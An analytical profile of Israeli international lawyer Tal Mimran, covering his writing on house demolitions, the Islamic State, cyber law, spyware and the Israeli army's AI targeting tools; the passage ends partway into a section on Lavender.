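# Tal Mimran's career in international law, cyber operations and military AI

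## Government service, doctorate and early work on terrorism law, to 2021

As of December 2026, Tal Mimran is an Israeli international lawyer who teaches at Zefat Academic College and holds research posts at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and at Tachlith, an Israeli policy institute. His views on military AI attract interest because he gave Israeli commanders legal advice during reserve duty and now writes as a scholar about the software that helps the same army choose its targets.

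### The law that applies in war

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, sets the rules for fighting wars. Each side may aim only at fighters and military objects. It must not attack if it expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and it must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. International human rights law consists of the treaties and customs that require states to respect individuals' rights, such as the rights to life and property. Its drafters mostly had peacetime in mind, but courts and UN bodies widely hold that it still applies in war.

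IHL and human rights law can conflict. Under IHL, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter on sight, while human rights law lets a police officer kill only as a last resort. In *The Islamic State of Horror* (2021), Mimran set out how different bodies deal with the overlap. The International Court of Justice treats IHL as the more specific law, which prevails when the two conflict. The European Court of Human Rights interprets human rights law in the light of IHL. The UN Human Rights Committee, in General Comment 36, its 2018 interpretation of the right to life, emphasizes how the two complement each other. Israel denies that the human rights treaties bind it outside its territory, and in the West Bank in particular, though its Supreme Court has applied them there several times.

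Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. Each government chooses its own procedure, and the article gives no outside body the power to check the result. The article binds only parties to the Protocol, and Israel is not one. But Israel is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and General Comment 36, which interprets that covenant, also calls for legal review of new weapons.

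### Government, the army and the Israel Democracy Institute

Mimran worked as a lawyer in the Ministry of Justice's Department for International Agreements and Litigation, according to his Hebrew University of Jerusalem profile page, *Tal Mimran*. He also represented Israel before UN human rights bodies, according to Tachlith's *Dr. Tal Mimran*. Israel has joined six of the main UN human rights treaties, each monitored by a committee of experts. Governments send periodic reports to these committees, which publish criticism and recommendations in response. A ministry lawyer appearing before a committee speaks for the state and defends its record.

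Mimran served in the reserves as an operational legal adviser. According to Tachlith, he advised the head of Southern Command, the regional command responsible for the Gaza front. Two older profiles, Peres Academic College's *ד"ר טל מימרן* and an earlier Hebrew University of Jerusalem page titled *Tal Mimran*, instead place his service in the international law department of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). These may well describe the same job, since military lawyers can belong to a central department and advise a commander in the field. His published profiles give neither his first degrees nor the dates of his government and army service. Without those dates, it is unclear which operations he advised on and whether the army was already using AI in them.

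At the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank in Jerusalem, Mimran worked in a programme on national security and democracy and co-wrote its Hebrew newsletter, *Terrorism and Democracy*. The institute's page *Adv. Tal Mimran* lists short analyses from this period, several of them written with Amichai Cohen, a professor of international law at Ono Academic College, and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University. They discuss, among other questions, whether the International Criminal Court could hear cases about Israeli settlements and what a self-declared caliphate would need to count as a state. Mimran also edited *Law Online*, an internet journal on human rights, which published some of his comments on court rulings.

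### House demolitions: cost without benefit

In one of those comments, written with Cohen in 2014, Mimran began an argument he continued for years about the army's practice of demolishing the family homes of people who attack Israelis. The power comes from Regulation 119, an emergency rule that Israel inherited from the British government of Palestine. A military commander can order a demolition on well-founded suspicion, without a conviction, even if the relatives who lose the house knew nothing about the attack.

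Israel used the measure from 1967 until 2005, when a committee under Major General Udi Shani recommended stopping. The army took it up again in 2008, after the Shin Bet, the internal security service, asked for its return in response to attacks by residents of East Jerusalem. (The New Republic dates the official return to 2014, when the army destroyed the home of a man who had driven into a crowd at a Jerusalem stop.)

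Cohen and Mimran expanded the comment into a 102-page study for the institute, *Cost without Benefit*. Its title page is dated December 2015, while the publication list on Sapir Academic College's *Dr. Mimran Tal* puts it in 2016. Cohen and Mimran (2015) start from the army's justification, which is that the prospect of losing the house deters future attackers and that this benefit outweighs the harm. The army does not claim that the family is guilty. Because its argument depends on facts, Cohen and Mimran put the burden of proof on the army and argue that if it cannot show deterrence, the moral case also fails.

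The legal case for home demolitions also depends on deterrence. The Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits collective punishment, but the Supreme Court has held since the 1980s that a demolition is a deterrent and therefore not a punishment. Cohen said in The Media Line's *Israel's Punitive Home Demolition Policy* (2023) that the measure would "most certainly be illegal" if the courts did not think it effective.

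Cohen and Mimran found no data to support the belief that house demolitions deter terrorism in the long term. The army had run the policy for decades without an empirical study, and judges and officials had rejected the idea that statistics could settle the matter. In an op-ed for the Israel Democracy Institute, *Are House Demolitions an Effective Tool in the Battle Against Terrorism?*, Mimran cited Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev's study of the first intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, which found that attacks rose after demolitions. He also cited the Shani committee's conclusion that the hatred a demolition causes is greater than its deterrent effect.

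Neither is decisive. Armies demolish more houses when violence is already rising, so a rise in attacks afterwards may have other causes. The committee's detailed reports stayed secret, and the public saw only a slide presentation that the army gave a freedom-of-information group.

The op-ed goes too far when it asserts that there are no data in favour of demolitions. In *Counter-suicide-terrorism*, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2010) had matched records of demolished houses with all suicide attacks on Israeli targets during the second intifada, using differences in place and time to isolate the effect. They found that demolishing attackers' homes brought an immediate and significant fall in suicide attacks. Their finding does not refute the study's claim about the long term, because the effect could be short-lived. Cohen himself later described the effect shown by limited research as "very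 local and temporary". But the phrase "without benefit" was stronger than the evidence allowed.

The more original part of the study asks why officials revived a policy three years after their own experts had advised against it. Cohen and Mimran look for an answer in the psychology of judgement. They go through seven known biases, among them loss aversion (people fear a loss more than they value an equal gain), overconfidence, and availability bias, which makes an event seem likely because examples come easily to mind. A recent attack is vivid, and an attack that a demolition provokes a year later is hard to trace back. They conclude that the revival owed more to a mistaken impression than to malice. An abstract argument about bias cannot prove what went on in particular officials' heads, and the same list could explain nearly any decision one disagrees with. Their remedies are practical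 all the same, and do not depend on the diagnosis being right in every detail:

- people with no stake in the policy should re-examine it at intervals;
- someone should have the job of arguing against it;
- those who collect the information should work apart from those who decide;
- the data should measure the result that the policy aims at;
- an independent body should oversee the reasoning, since courts too find it hard to weigh such questions.

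In January 2016, Mimran published a comment of his own, *בין יעילות למשלימות* ("Between Effectiveness and Complementarity"), on a Supreme Court case about the home of a man named Aliwa, who had commanded the cell that murdered an Israeli couple. The majority declined to reopen the old precedents. On deterrence, it relied on classified material from the state. The court's president had said in an earlier case that this material showed a fair number of would-be attackers had held back for fear of what would happen to their families' homes. The court acknowledged that the material was a collection of information, not research.

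Justice Menachem Mazuz dissented, and Mimran sides with him. Mazuz pointed out that Regulation 119 is in a chapter headed "penalties", and that deterrence is an ordinary aim of criminal punishment, so a measure described as a deterrent can still be a punishment. He wanted the state to answer the legal objections seriously and the court to test the evidence for effectiveness.

Mimran also argues from Israel's self-interest. Under the principle of complementarity, the International Criminal Court steps in only where a state's own legal system does not genuinely deal with a case. If Israel's Supreme Court reviewed the army's conduct properly, international judges would have less reason to do so. A government lawyer could accept this argument without conceding that demolitions are wrong, which is presumably why Mimran makes it. The argument is limited, though, because complementarity depends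 on whether a state investigates and prosecutes individuals, and a ruling on a petition against a demolition order does neither.

### The doctorate and the Islamic State

Mimran took his doctorate in international law at the Hebrew University under Shany, who had co-signed an expert opinion on the legality of house demolitions. HaMoked, an Israeli human rights organisation, published the opinion, which was filed in support of a 2014 petition. Mimran's dissertation was probably "The Islamic State and the International Westphalian Order" ("Westphalian" refers to the idea of a world made up of sovereign states). The university's *Shani Friedman* page lists that title under Shany's supervision, and it fits the articles Mimran was publishing. He held a Cheshin fellowship from the law faculty and a scholarship from the university's president. Sapir Academic College also lists the 2021 Shaw Prize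 for an outstanding doctoral thesis in international law, but doesn't name the body that awards it.

The Islamic State was an awkward case for lawyers. It declared a caliphate in June 2014 and ran courts, police and public services across large parts of Iraq and Syria, but no government recognised it as a state. It lost its last territory in 2019. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they act in self-defence against an armed attack. Iraq had asked for foreign help against the group, but Syria had not invited the US-led coalition. The United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey therefore wrote to the Security Council to claim self-defence, relying on the doctrine that a state may strike an armed group on foreign soil when the government there is unable or unwilling to stop it. The doctrine's legal status is disputed. In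 2004 the International Court of Justice had described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another, although three of its judges objected that the Charter does not require the attacker to be a state.

*From Apology to Functionalism* (Mimran, 2020) proposes a way around the dispute: lawyers should ask for which purposes the Islamic State acted like a state, rather than whether it was one. It controlled land and people and waged war from its territory, so other countries could have treated it as a state, but only for the purposes of self-defence and collective security. Mimran prefers this approach to doctrines of unclear status, which he thinks may undermine the legal order that states invoke them to protect. The article appeared in the *Israel Law Review*, a peer-reviewed journal of which Shany was one of two editors-in-chief.

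The functional approach has precedents, some of which Mimran collected a year later. India was a member of the UN before it became independent, and Taiwan takes part in some international bodies. Applied to the use of force, the approach is attractive because it leaves the rules against attacking states unchanged. But anyone who agrees with the three judges doesn't need it, because on their view self-defence already covers armed groups. The bombs also fell on land that was legally Syria's, and treating the group as a state for one purpose doesn't by itself explain why Syria's rights could be overridden. That leaves open much the same question that the "unable or unwilling" doctrine was meant to answer.

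*The Islamic State of Horror*, which Mimran published in October 2021, turns from the campaign to the group's own crimes: mass executions, torture, sexual violence, the use of child soldiers, and acts against the Yazidi minority that may amount to genocide. To examine who is legally responsible, Mimran works through the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission drew up in 2001. Article 10 covers rebels who become a country's new government or found a new state, and the Islamic State did neither. Article 9 covers people who take over public functions because the authorities have collapsed and someone has to act, which does not fit a group that drove the authorities out to replace them.

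Under the duty of due diligence, Iraq and Syria might be responsible for failing to prevent and punish the crimes. Mimran leaves the question partly open. Iraq asked for a UN team to help investigate, but Syria refused to cooperate with international efforts, so much depends on what the investigations achieve.

Mimran concludes that the Islamic State itself is responsible, under general principles of law. He reasons that an armed group that governs territory has some duties under international law, and that these duties would be meaningless if breaking them had no consequences. He attributes to the group the acts of its members, as well as attacks abroad by non-members that the group claimed. But he concedes that no mechanism exists to make an armed group compensate its victims, and that the group's members have scattered and most of its property is seized, lost or hidden.

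Mimran therefore turns finally to prosecuting individuals at the International Criminal Court. He argues that Iraq and Syria would not refer the case because they would fear scrutiny of their own officials. He wants the Security Council to refer it instead, treating the Islamic State as the de facto sovereign of the land it held from 2014 to 2017 and limiting the court to that land and period.

He acknowledges two difficulties. The court's prosecutor has so far accepted only referrals of whole situations, to avoid appearing to take sides. The harder difficulty is that China and Russia had already vetoed a referral. The functional reading is meant to narrow the referral so that reluctant governments can accept it more easily. The court doesn't need that reading to have jurisdiction, because the Security Council can refer a situation in any country, whether or not that country has joined the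 court. But limiting the referral by place and time alone would not exclude Iraqi, Syrian and coalition forces from the prosecutor's scrutiny, because they fought on the same land in the same years.

By the time this article came out, Mimran was signing his work as research director of the Hebrew University's Federmann Cyber Security Research Center.

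## Cyber law and digital rights at the Hebrew University, from 2020

### Posts and dates

The Cyber Law Program in the Hebrew University's law faculty is part of the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center and studies how law applies to hacking, surveillance and digital technology. Shany has directed the program since 2017. The center also has visiting scholars and a legal clinic. The International Law Forum is the faculty's seminar on international law research.

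Mimran was research director of the Center and ran the Forum as its academic coordinator, a post listed as academic director on his current Hebrew University of Jerusalem profile. The profile lists both jobs as past and gives the dates 2014–2024, but it is unclear whether these cover both. The 2014 date may apply only to the Forum, since Shany began directing the cyber programme only in 2017. Mimran signed an article with both titles in November 2023, which is consistent with an end in 2024. Some older profiles still list both jobs as current. He remains a research fellow at the Center.

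Mimran's profiles list research for "Three Generations of Digital Human Rights", a European Research Council project at the Hebrew University, but don't give dates for his postdoctoral years. He is now an affiliate of the university. He headed a programme on digital human rights at Tachlith, where he is now a senior fellow. He was a research fellow at Zefat Academic College in 2022 and an adjunct lecturer there in late 2023, and is now an associate professor there. He has also taught at Peres Academic College, and Sapir College's *Lecturers Page Dr. Mimran Tal* lists his master's course on law, technology and security.

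Outside Israel, Mimran belongs to several working groups of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, which publishes research on the law of cyber operations. He sat on a selection committee for its 2023 conference. He also advises international organisations and companies, according to The Loop's *Articles by Tal Mimran*, and The Conversation describes the companies as technology companies. The profiles don't name these clients, which matters when he writes about what technology companies owe the public.

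### Israel's legal position on cyberattacks

In April 2020 hackers attacked Israel's water facilities. Israeli officials alleged that Iran had tried to tamper with the chlorine levels, and Israel reportedly responded with a cyberattack on an Iranian port. Late that year hackers hit three Israeli companies. One group stole client data from Shirbit, an insurer, and when Shirbit refused to pay, the group announced that it was selling the data. Another took data from Amital Data, which makes software for importers, and asked for no ransom, so observers suspected it wanted to learn who supplies Israel's critical infrastructure. The same group leaked material from Habana Labs, an AI chipmaker owned by Intel.

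On 8 December 2020 Roy Schöndorf, Israel's deputy attorney general for international law, gave a speech at the US Naval War College that CCDCOE's *National position of Israel (2020)* reproduces as the country's official view. His main points were these:

- A cyber operation counts as a use of force only if it causes, or someone would expect it to cause, physical damage, injury or death.
- In war, IHL's rules on attacks likewise cover only operations expected to damage physical objects, though disabling a hospital's systems can break the separate duty to protect medical units.
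- The ban on intervening in another state's affairs can cover help for hacker groups, such as telling them where a country's systems are weak.
- States have no customary duty of due diligence in cyberspace, meaning a duty to stop others from using their territory to harm another state.
- A state that suffers an attack may keep its evidence secret and need not always give notice before it takes countermeasures.

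In *Israel, Cyberattacks and International Law*, Mimran and Shany (2020) read the speech as a change of strategy. Israel had relied on strong defences and quiet retaliation, but they argued that this no longer seemed enough as attacks grew more frequent and harmful. They argued that international law offered further tools: standards of conduct, public attribution and joint sanctions. It might also persuade states to restrain themselves and control the hackers they harbour. Mimran and Shany left open whether any of this would work better than the old approach.

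The evidence for a change of strategy is mostly timing, and the timing of the company hacks fits poorly. Shirbit acknowledged the attack against it only a week before the speech, and the Habana leak came afterwards. The attack on the water system fits better. Johansson (2021) offers another explanation in *Definitional doom*. She thinks Israel would probably not have spoken if Iran's General Staff had not published its own legal statement in July 2020.

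Johansson's comparison also makes the "turn to law" look less like a commitment. Iran treats a wide range of conduct as unlawful, including any operation meant to influence voters. This lets it condemn many operations and justify its responses, but Johansson notes that it soon broke its own standard by sending threatening messages to American voters. Israel sets a high threshold for calling an operation unlawful, which leaves it free to act. Iran regards sovereignty as a rule that foreign interference can break, while Israel treats it as a general concept, except where territory is concerned. The two enemies nearly agree on what counts as a use of force, since both require physical effects. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt suspects that Iran wants to deny the United States a pretext for a military strike.

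Under Israel's reading of international law, the theft of Shirbit's client data was not a use of force. The law gave Israel less basis for complaint than Mimran and Shany's list of tools suggests. Mimran returned to this problem three years later.

### The cybersecurity bill

Israel was also trying to strengthen its defences at home. In February 2021 the Prime Minister's Office published a bill to give the National Cyber Directorate powers over private computer networks. The directorate had until then been mainly a policy and advisory body. A longer version of the bill had stalled after 2018. Even the security services had objected to the directorate's ambitions, in a leaked 2017 memo that carried the names of the Mossad, the Shin Bet, the IDF and the Defence Ministry.

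Mimran and Shany examined the new bill with Deborah Housen-Couriel, a lawyer on the Center's advisory board. She had helped draft the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert guide to how international law applies in cyberspace. The bill would have let the directorate ask a court, without the company present, for permission to enter the company's servers. The company would pay, and the directorate would not be liable.

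Housen-Couriel, Mimran and Shany argue in *Israel’s Version of Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2021) that the power is probably unnecessary. Companies had been cooperating, and the three lawyers had seen no strong sign that any had refused help in a crisis. If so, the bill would put customers' privacy and companies' intellectual property at risk for little gain. It might also weaken security, because a business that expects the state to rescue it has less reason to protect itself. The bill didn't explain how the directorate would work with the regulators already in charge of cybersecurity in banking, health and other sectors, or whether it could pass data to foreign intelligence services.

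They also found the law's two-year limit odd. The government said the law was urgent because of the move to remote work during the pandemic, but they saw little sense in making such a large change for two years unless someone hoped to extend it. They wanted a permanent law with proper oversight.

The argument from cooperation is weaker than it looks, because emergency powers exist for the rare company that refuses, and a good record so far does not mean that none will. The objections to secret hearings and to freedom from liability hold even if the power is sometimes needed.

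The government made a third attempt at legislation in January 2026, when it published the bill described in *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). The bill would set minimum standards for essential organisations and let officials issue binding instructions during severe attacks, with up to two years in prison for refusal. It would also address part of the privacy complaint by requiring the authorities to use personal data only for cybersecurity and keep it for at most two years.

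### Checking technology before its use

Mimran and Shany next wrote about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, in a chapter of CCDCOE's *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Armed Conflict* (2022). They propose making privacy part of the Article 36 review, so that governments deal with it before an army adopts a technology.

Since the article covers all international law that binds the state, they argue, a review must consider human rights law as well as IHL. IHL has few rules on privacy, so human rights law fills the gap as long as it doesn't contradict IHL. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, and the UN Human Rights Committee reads "arbitrary" to include interference that is unnecessary or disproportionate. A review should therefore identify possible intrusions,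 assess whether safeguards can prevent or reduce them, and determine whether any that remain are justified.

An ordinary review of an autonomous weapon, which can choose and attack targets without a person in control, covers whether it can tell fighters from civilians and how often it mistakes one for the other. Mimran and Shany would also ask where the weapon gets its information. It may need facial and gait recognition, records of phone and online activity, and constant observation of whole districts. They point to the US drone programme in Pakistan, which watched large areas for "patterns of life" that might reveal membership of an armed group, and to human rights groups' reports of mental harm among people living under the drones.

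At the first step, the reviewers would record that the system intrudes on an entire population, most of whom will never be targets. At the second, they would consider limits on what data the army collects, how long it keeps the data and who may see it. Finally, they would ask whether the security need is serious enough to justify the remaining surveillance. The review would probably produce rules for handling data rather than a ban on the weapon. A major software update would arguably require a new review.

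The chapter is stricter about devices that enhance soldiers' bodies or minds. Reviewers would ask whether a soldier can remove the device and switch off recording when off duty. Mimran and Shany think a device will most probably violate privacy, whatever it does, if the soldier has not given free and informed consent. They doubt that consent within an army can always be free.

Mimran and Shany count a surveillance system as a "means of warfare" under Article 36 if it can collect information about potential targets. Väljataga (2025), in *Complementary, but imperfect*, notes that a strict reading of the article covers only a weapon's normal expected use. It leaves out data collection for decision-support software, which suggests options while a person decides. On that reading, much of the surveillance in the example falls outside the review requirement. Mimran and Shany also acknowledge a practical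 problem when a civilian intelligence agency gathers the data and the army only uses it.

Israel's position on both the Protocol and the human rights treaties would let it reject the privacy argument about surveillance in Gaza at the first step. Mimran and Shany answer that states outside the Protocol should still review new weapons to avoid breaking the rules that do bind them. That is a good reason to hold a review, but it doesn't by itself show that the review should cover privacy.

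Mimran also argued for early checks on police spyware. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Governments had reportedly used it against journalists and activists when, in January 2022, the newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel's police had used NSO products on Israelis, at times without a warrant. An official inquiry under Deputy Attorney General Amit Merari largely rejected the claim about warrants, but found four cases in which the police had exceeded a warrant's terms. It also found that the police had knowingly collected more data than the law allowed, and that NSO's servers held some of it.

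Parliament's constitution committee took up the report in 2023. The police's legal adviser told the committee that the force had tried to use Saifan, its version of Pegasus, more than 1,000 times without fully understanding what the software could do. Courts had refused six requests. Mimran and Lior Weinstein, then a researcher at Tachlith, call that number alarming in *A Path Forward for Israel Following the NSO Scandal* (2023). Judges cannot properly weigh an intrusion if the police requesting it don't know how far it goes. This makes the low refusal rate harder to defend, although the rate alone could mean that the police brought only strong cases.

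Mimran and Weinstein propose that the parliamentary subcommittee, which met behind closed doors, publish its conclusions without the secret details. They also propose that Israel join international efforts to write rules for spyware, and that a body with legal, ethical and technical members examine such products early in their development. Israel reviewed them only when a company sought a licence for use, marketing or sale. By then the company had spent its money, and a demand for major changes could cripple the project.

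In early 2024, after the United States announced visa restrictions on people involved in the misuse of spyware, Mimran repeated the last proposal in The Jerusalem Post with Eden Farber, also of Tachlith. They argued that early supervision would protect the industry's revenue and Israel's standing with its allies. As with house demolitions, Mimran gave officials a reason to accept limits even if they didn't share his concern for rights.

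Early review would help with one half of the scandal. Saifan gathered more information than the police could lawfully have, and engineers can correct that in the design. The abuse of Pegasus abroad had more to do with who bought it and whom they chose to watch, which a reviewer cannot know while the product is still being designed. Controls on sales and use would have to address that abuse.

### Hacking and the Gaza blackout

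After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Mimran tested Israel's legal position against the war in a post for West Point's Lieber Institute, *Cyberspace – the Hidden Aspect of the Conflict* (2023). Hackers sympathetic to the Palestinians kept the Jerusalem Post's website down for two days by flooding it with requests. Others leaked students' personal data from Ono Academic College. One group broke into Red Alert, an app that warns Israelis of rockets, and falsely warned users that a nuclear bomb was coming.

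Israel could hardly call these operations unlawful attacks under IHL, because it interprets an attack as requiring physical damage and does not count data as an object. On that interpretation, leaking files or blocking a website falls outside the duty to spare civilians. France holds that the duty can protect civilian data. Mimran suggests that Israel accepts this limit because it trusts its defences and wants freedom for its own operations. In 2020 he and Shany had stressed what Israel could gain by invoking international law. His later emphasis on the claims that Israel's interpretation prevented it from making is much closer to Johansson's view.

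The post then discusses Israel's own conduct. On 27 October, as the ground operation expanded, Gaza lost most of its internet connection for about 34 hours. The World Health Organization's director-general said ambulances could not reach the injured, and the Palestine Red Crescent lost all contact with its operations room. Mimran attributes the blackout to Israel and considers the duties to protect medical staff, let relief through, and warn civilians before attacks that may affect them.

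Mimran accepts that the blackout got in the way of medical teams and relief, and says Israel should have worked out technical arrangements beforehand. He weighs this against the protection of Israel's soldiers and the blackout's short duration. He is more lenient about warnings, because the army also used leaflets, television, phone calls and text messages, many of which don't need the internet. This argument is weak, since the blackout affected telecommunications generally. If the Red Crescent could not reach its own staff, families could not count on a warning call either. He concludes that Israel seems aware of the problem and is making efforts to address it, but the post gives little evidence of what those efforts achieved.

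Mimran also considers whether Israel must keep Gaza online at all. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, the internet does not count as indispensable to civilians' survival. But in the Al-Bassiouni case, Israel's Supreme Court held that Israel had to keep supplying electricity after it left Gaza, because decades of control had made the territory dependent on Israeli power. Mimran asks whether the same reasoning might extend to internet service, which people relied on to find relatives, medical help and safer places, but he does not take a position. He argues that even without such a duty, Israel may not deliberately obstruct relief, and that a new occupation of Gaza would increase its obligations.

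### Companies and the public in cyber conflict

Private companies supplied part of Gaza's connection, and companies elsewhere now do work once expected of governments. Mimran's European Research Council research starts from this shift. His project profile at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem describes big technology companies as possible "new duty holders" because states depend on them for critical infrastructure, dual-use technology and cyber defence, while international law still mainly addresses states. He asks whether companies should therefore have a larger role in discussions of how the law applies to cyberspace and in the bodies that manage digital risks.

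His test case is Microsoft, which helped to defend Ukrainian government networks against Russian attacks after the invasion of 2022. The case clearly shows the dependence, since Microsoft could have chosen not to help and a country at war may not be able to replace such a supplier quickly. It is less clear that international law should impose the duty on Microsoft directly, because Ukraine could write obligations into a contract and the United States, where the company is based, could legislate.

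The most serious objection to a separate human rights duty on companies is that it could give a government an excuse when it fails to act. Human rights law already requires states to regulate companies, and states have the courts, the police and the public mandate to do it. Shany (2025), in *Big Tech Companies’ Obligations under International Human Rights Law*, critically examines three attempts to extend that law to big technology companies. Giving companies a say in making the rules raises a different worry. Kilovaty (2020), in *Privatized Cybersecurity Law*, argues that technology companies have already become informal lawmakers on cybersecurity, and doubts that the public is the main beneficiary.

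These objections weigh more against giving companies influence than against giving them duties. A company can be forbidden to cut off a hospital's service in wartime without having helped write the rule. Mimran combines the two ideas, but the case for duties would be stronger on its own.

In October 2025 he turned from companies to the people who live through cyberattacks, writing with Daphna Canetti, who heads the political psychology laboratory at the University of Haifa, and Gal Dor, a doctoral researcher there who studies public opinion in cyber conflict. *From missiles to malware, hybrid war is rewriting global security* discusses the war between Israel and Iran, in which hackers on both sides timed operations to coincide with missiles and air strikes. Groups linked to Iran struck Israeli services, and Predatory Sparrow, which the three describe as affiliated with Israel, hit Iranian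 fuel and financial systems.

Their main claim is that even a cyberattack that kills nobody can cause fear, anger and anxiety, which weaken trust in institutions and push people towards political extremes. If so, repairing the servers fixes only part of the damage. They want governments to prepare leaders through joint crisis exercises, protect hospitals and warning apps such as Red Alert, counter disinformation, and build international rules for states and the hackers who act for them.

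The essay gives no figures for these effects, and it moves quickly from one war to a "template" for future conflict. The idea of "defending minds" also needs more care, because a government that decides which messages endanger public trust can use that power against its critics. The essay includes none of the safeguards that Mimran had demanded of the cyber directorate in 2021. The call for international rules is sounder. A rule that protects civilians from non-physical disruption would cover the false alarm on Red Alert, but it would also restrict groups like Predatory Sparrow and require Israel to give up the high threshold it announced in 2020.

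## The Israeli army's use of AI, 2023 to 2026

### The call for a legal review

In early 2023, several senior officers told the Israeli press that the army was using AI in its attacks, for example to help determine whether a target was military or civilian. Mimran and Lior Weinstein responded on 1 March in the Lieber Institute's *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* (2023). They called the announcements "premature" and thought the army was working by trial and error on the battlefield. They understood why it had gone public, since a show of technical superiority may deter enemies. But they warned that other states could now cite Israel's example to justify using such tools, including against Israel.

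Their legal argument runs as follows:

1. AI targeting tools are a means of warfare, even if they are not weapons. The post gives the parallel case of a cyberattack that disables air defences so that aircraft can strike.
2. Article 36 does not bind Israel, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does.
3. General Comment 36 reads the covenant's right to life as calling for preventive measures, including legal review of new weapons.
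4. Israel should therefore review its AI tools and check whether they are indiscriminate or cause disproportionate harm to civilians.

Shany was a co-rapporteur of the comment, and Just Security's *Yuval Shany* lists him as a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee.

The third step is the weakest. A year later, Mimran and three co-authors conceded that the comment is not binding in itself and had been controversial. Israel also denies that the covenant applies outside its territory. The first step is also disputable, because on the strict reading that Väljataga describes, Article 36 does not cover the data collection behind such software.

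Mimran and Weinstein also return to the better argument from the 2022 chapter with Shany, that a weapons review helps a state outside the Protocol obey the rules that do bind it. This argument doesn't depend on the covenant. They point out that the United States reviews its weapons though it hasn't joined the Protocol.

They ended by saying that the army seemed to want tools that complement human decisions. They praised its insistence on a human in the loop, a person who must approve any action before it happens, as a positive example for others.

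### What the systems do, and who answers for a mistake

Mimran repeatedly refers to three systems in his writing on targeting. The descriptions of the first two here come from a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted.

- The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) searches intercepted communications, satellite images and other data, and suggests targets such as tunnels and rockets.
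- Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
- Fire Factory takes targets that the army has already approved, calculates the munitions, assigns the targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023).

Mimran places Fire Factory before the choice of targets, whereas Bloomberg places it after. He told AFCEA, an American association for military communications, that Fire Factory evaluates and sorts information collected by another system, the Alchemist. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), an NPR report, he placed the Gospel last in the chain. The difference between the two accounts matters because a scheduling tool needs much less legal scrutiny than one that helps decide what is a target.

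These systems are attractive because they are fast. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

In the Bloomberg report of July 2023, Mimran asked, "if the AI is not explainable, then who do we blame for the mistake?" An AI system is explainable if the people using it can understand why it reached a result. Mimran added that a single mistake could wipe out a family. DailyAI's *Israel deploys advanced AI onto the battlefield* repeated his comment.

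The Jerusalem Post examined the question and found no answer. The officer in charge of the target bank understands intelligence but not software, the engineers may have had nothing to do with the strike, and the drone pilot relies on the approval of others. Colonel Uri, an army technologist, had told Bloomberg that he was sometimes satisfied if he could trace the important steps of the process without knowing what every part of a neural network did. That may be enough to find a fault afterwards, but it is less useful to an officer who has a few minutes to decide whether a recommendation is wrong.

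### The 2024 posts

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the army used these systems in a much larger war. That November, +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, described the Gospel as part of a "mass assassination factory". Mimran answered such reporting in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024). He wrote it with Magda Pacholska, a researcher on military AI at the Asser Institute in the Netherlands; Lena Trabucco, a visiting scholar at the US Naval War College; and Gal Dahan, then a master's student at the Hebrew University.

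The four argue that critics misunderstand both armies and software. The Gospel is a decision-support system that doesn't fire anything or make decisions. Commanders may ignore its advice, and every target needs a commander's authorisation. The four still call it a means of warfare that should undergo legal review. They also acknowledge the danger of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. This is hard to avoid in heavy fighting, so a commander's freedom to ignore the Gospel is weaker protection than it sounds. They want training to address the bias.

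They point out that armies rarely hold anyone responsible for battlefield mistakes, with or without AI. A system whose output cannot be explained may make investigations even harder.

On 3 April 2024 +972 and its sister site Local Call published a long account of Lavender, which Fortune (2024) summarised the next day. Mimran and Dahan, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, responded on 20 April on the international law blog Opinio Juris. They set out a legal review in three stages:

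1. Does a treaty or customary rule specifically prohibit or restrict this means of warfare? They find no such rule for military AI.
2. Might its use break a general prohibition, such as the rules protecting the environment? They answer that the Gospel and Fire Factory don't do so directly, because they "merely support decision-making processes".
3. Is it compatible with the Martens Clause, an old principle that tests conduct in war against humanity and the public conscience where no specific rule applies?

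The second answer is too simple. Whether the software merely supports a decision depends on how much of the deciding humans do, which +972's sources disputed. In 2023 Mimran and Weinstein had wanted a review to find out whether the tools were indiscriminate or caused disproportionate harm. Finding that out requires error rates and tests under realistic conditions, even if the software is labelled "decision support".

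Mimran and Dahan propose to prohibit AI systems from making decisions without human input. They reason that the IHL standard for judging an attack is what a reasonable military commander would have done, and that a commander is a human being. They want a second authority to approve each target, followed by checks from lawyers and other experts, "without exceptions".

Mimran disagrees here with Israel, his former employer. In a 2024 submission to the UN on autonomous weapons, Israel wrote that international law doesn't require "human control" over the use of weapons, and that such control is only a possible aid to obeying other rules. Israel has a point, because a standard for judging commanders doesn't by itself show that a commander must make every decision. The better argument for the ban is that, in practice, somebody has to be able to notice that a target is a civilian and to answer for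 the decision afterwards.

### The "target room"

Mimran and Dahan cite +972's sources, who said that officers spent an average of about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked and checked little except that the target was male. The sources also said that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Mimran and Dahan call this alarming if accurate.

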